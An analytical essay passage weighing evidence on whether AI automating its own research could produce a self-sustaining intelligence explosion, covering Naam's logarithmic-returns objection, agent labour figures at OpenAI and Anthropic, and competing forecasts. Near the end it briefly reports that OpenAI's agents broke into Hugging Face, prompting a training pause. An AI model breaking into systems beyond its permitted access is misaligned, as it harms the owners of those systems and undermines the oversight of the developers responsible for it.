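AI could also get more out of the same compute by choosing better experiments. If its judgement made experimental compute twice as productive, the research input would increase by about 41%, assuming α = 0.5. But these gains must eventually run out. If human experts need a hundred equal-sized experiments to find an improvement, perfect judgement could at best reduce that to one, which would increase the research input tenfold.

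### Naam's case for logarithmic returns

Naam objects that extra agents bring far less than any of these exponents imply. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that in the clearest experiments with large teams, the difficulty of the problems a team can solve grows at best logarithmically with the number of agents. He extrapolates the curves to a billion agents and finds gains many orders of magnitude smaller than those in the models that predict an intelligence explosion.

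If the pace of research rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, Naam would be right that the loop could not sustain itself. Suppose β is 0.5 and a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers. When the software doubles, so does the number of researchers. Under logarithmic returns, this doubling makes research only 10% faster, while harder ideas make it 29% slower, so progress slows from the start. With λ = 0.7, the same doubling would make research 62% faster, more than enough to compensate.

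But the experiments mostly measured scores rather than the pace of progress. Naam himself cites a rule of thumb that five more points on Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly double the length of task an AI can complete. If every tenfold increase in agents added five points, the same experiment would show logarithmic returns in points but a power law in task length, with an exponent of about 0.3.

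The growth model also requires a larger team to finish its research sooner, but not to solve harder problems. Naam agrees that more agents are useful for speed, and Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 also suggest this. A team that finds the next improvement in one month instead of three has shortened the loop, even if a smaller team would have found it eventually. The improvement makes the next model more intelligent without changing the intelligence of the agents that found it.

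Most of these experiments also gave every agent the same problem. A company with a million AI researchers would have many problems and could assign a small team to each. Adding agents to a team might add little beyond ten, but the company could still gain from adding teams, as long as it had enough useful questions and enough compute to answer them.

Benchmarks can also make agents look more useful than they are. METR (2026) warns that agents may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* makes a similar point by comparing benchmarks with real work. Naam reports there that even on OpenAI internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

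Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt a λ of 1 or 1.4, but it doesn't show that λ is close to zero. The evidence is strongest for research that depends on a new concept, which a large team of similar agents may all miss. Naam expects AI to need such conceptual breakthroughs before its self-improvement could sustain itself.

### Evidence from AI companies

Naam also argues in the September essay that the loop is too weak in practice, and tentatively calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio λ/β, the ratio is between 0.1 and 0.2, below Davidson and Houlden's whole range.

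One of Naam's main pieces of evidence is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. The 124-fold figure is for a typical member of the research staff since December 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If tokens were a good measure of labour, these figures would imply an exponent of about 0.1.

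They are not a good measure here, because the researchers had barely used agents at the start. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have grown about 4.1-fold, not 124-fold. A 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then imply an exponent of about 0.33. If an agent's day is worth less, labour grew by less and the exponent is higher.

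The number of experiments is also a poor measure of research output, because better judgement could let a researcher learn more from fewer experiments. On the other hand, OpenAI notes that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so part of the 1.6-fold rise probably came from extra chips.

The November survey suggests that an agent's day of work is worth much less than a person's. Researchers who would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents imply that the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. By October, agents were working 5.7 days for each researcher's day, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Each agent-day would then be worth about an eighth of a person's day. The survey's 101 respondents said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still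 came mostly from people. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with agents, and one said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought that people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

There is a similar gap between activity and progress at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Yet METR found that Anthropic's models had improved only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

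With λ = 0.6, that would take about 2.4 times the labour. This is at least compatible with the two estimates METR quotes of how much AI raises researchers' productivity, about twofold and about fourfold. But both estimates come from researchers' own reports, and METR advises great caution about them. OpenAI's measure of its own progress suggests a smaller effect. Its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch gives for leading models since late 2024, and the two figures cover different periods.

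These modest gains come from partial automation and may be a poor guide to the gains from full automation. OpenAI's agents still write few tokens on high-level planning, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention. Suppose AI makes half of the research work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI then made the other half ten times faster too, it would be ten times as fast. This jump would be much smaller if the other half consisted of waiting for experiments, because replacing people wouldn't shorten the wait.

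Companies may also choose to go more slowly. Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or understand it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

### Faster and slower forecasts

Some forecasters expect the loop to run much faster than Davidson and Houlden do, and others expect it to stop much sooner. In the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median estimate of eight months for the step from AI that writes code better than any person to AI that is far better at AI research than the best human experts. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate that step with six years of AI progress at recent rates. Their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies.

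AI's rapid advance in mathematics supports the faster forecasts less than it might seem to, because it is better evidence that AI will have good research ideas than that it will be able to test them quickly. In both mathematics and AI research, a program can often score the result. But a program such as Lean can check a proof with comparatively little compute, whereas a single score in AI research may take weeks of a cluster's time.

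Ege Erdil, who modelled how fast chips can run language models, is among the sceptics. Davidson and Houlden report that in 2025 he and Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain from better algorithms. Davidson and Houlden themselves expect it to last for at least several tenfold gains.

In the same year, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expected human-level AI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. Besiroglu said that "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. The comparison is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change as fast as AI software does. It is a weaker argument against a software feedback loop inside one company,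 which needs researchers, chips and data but can run for some time before the rest of the economy changes.
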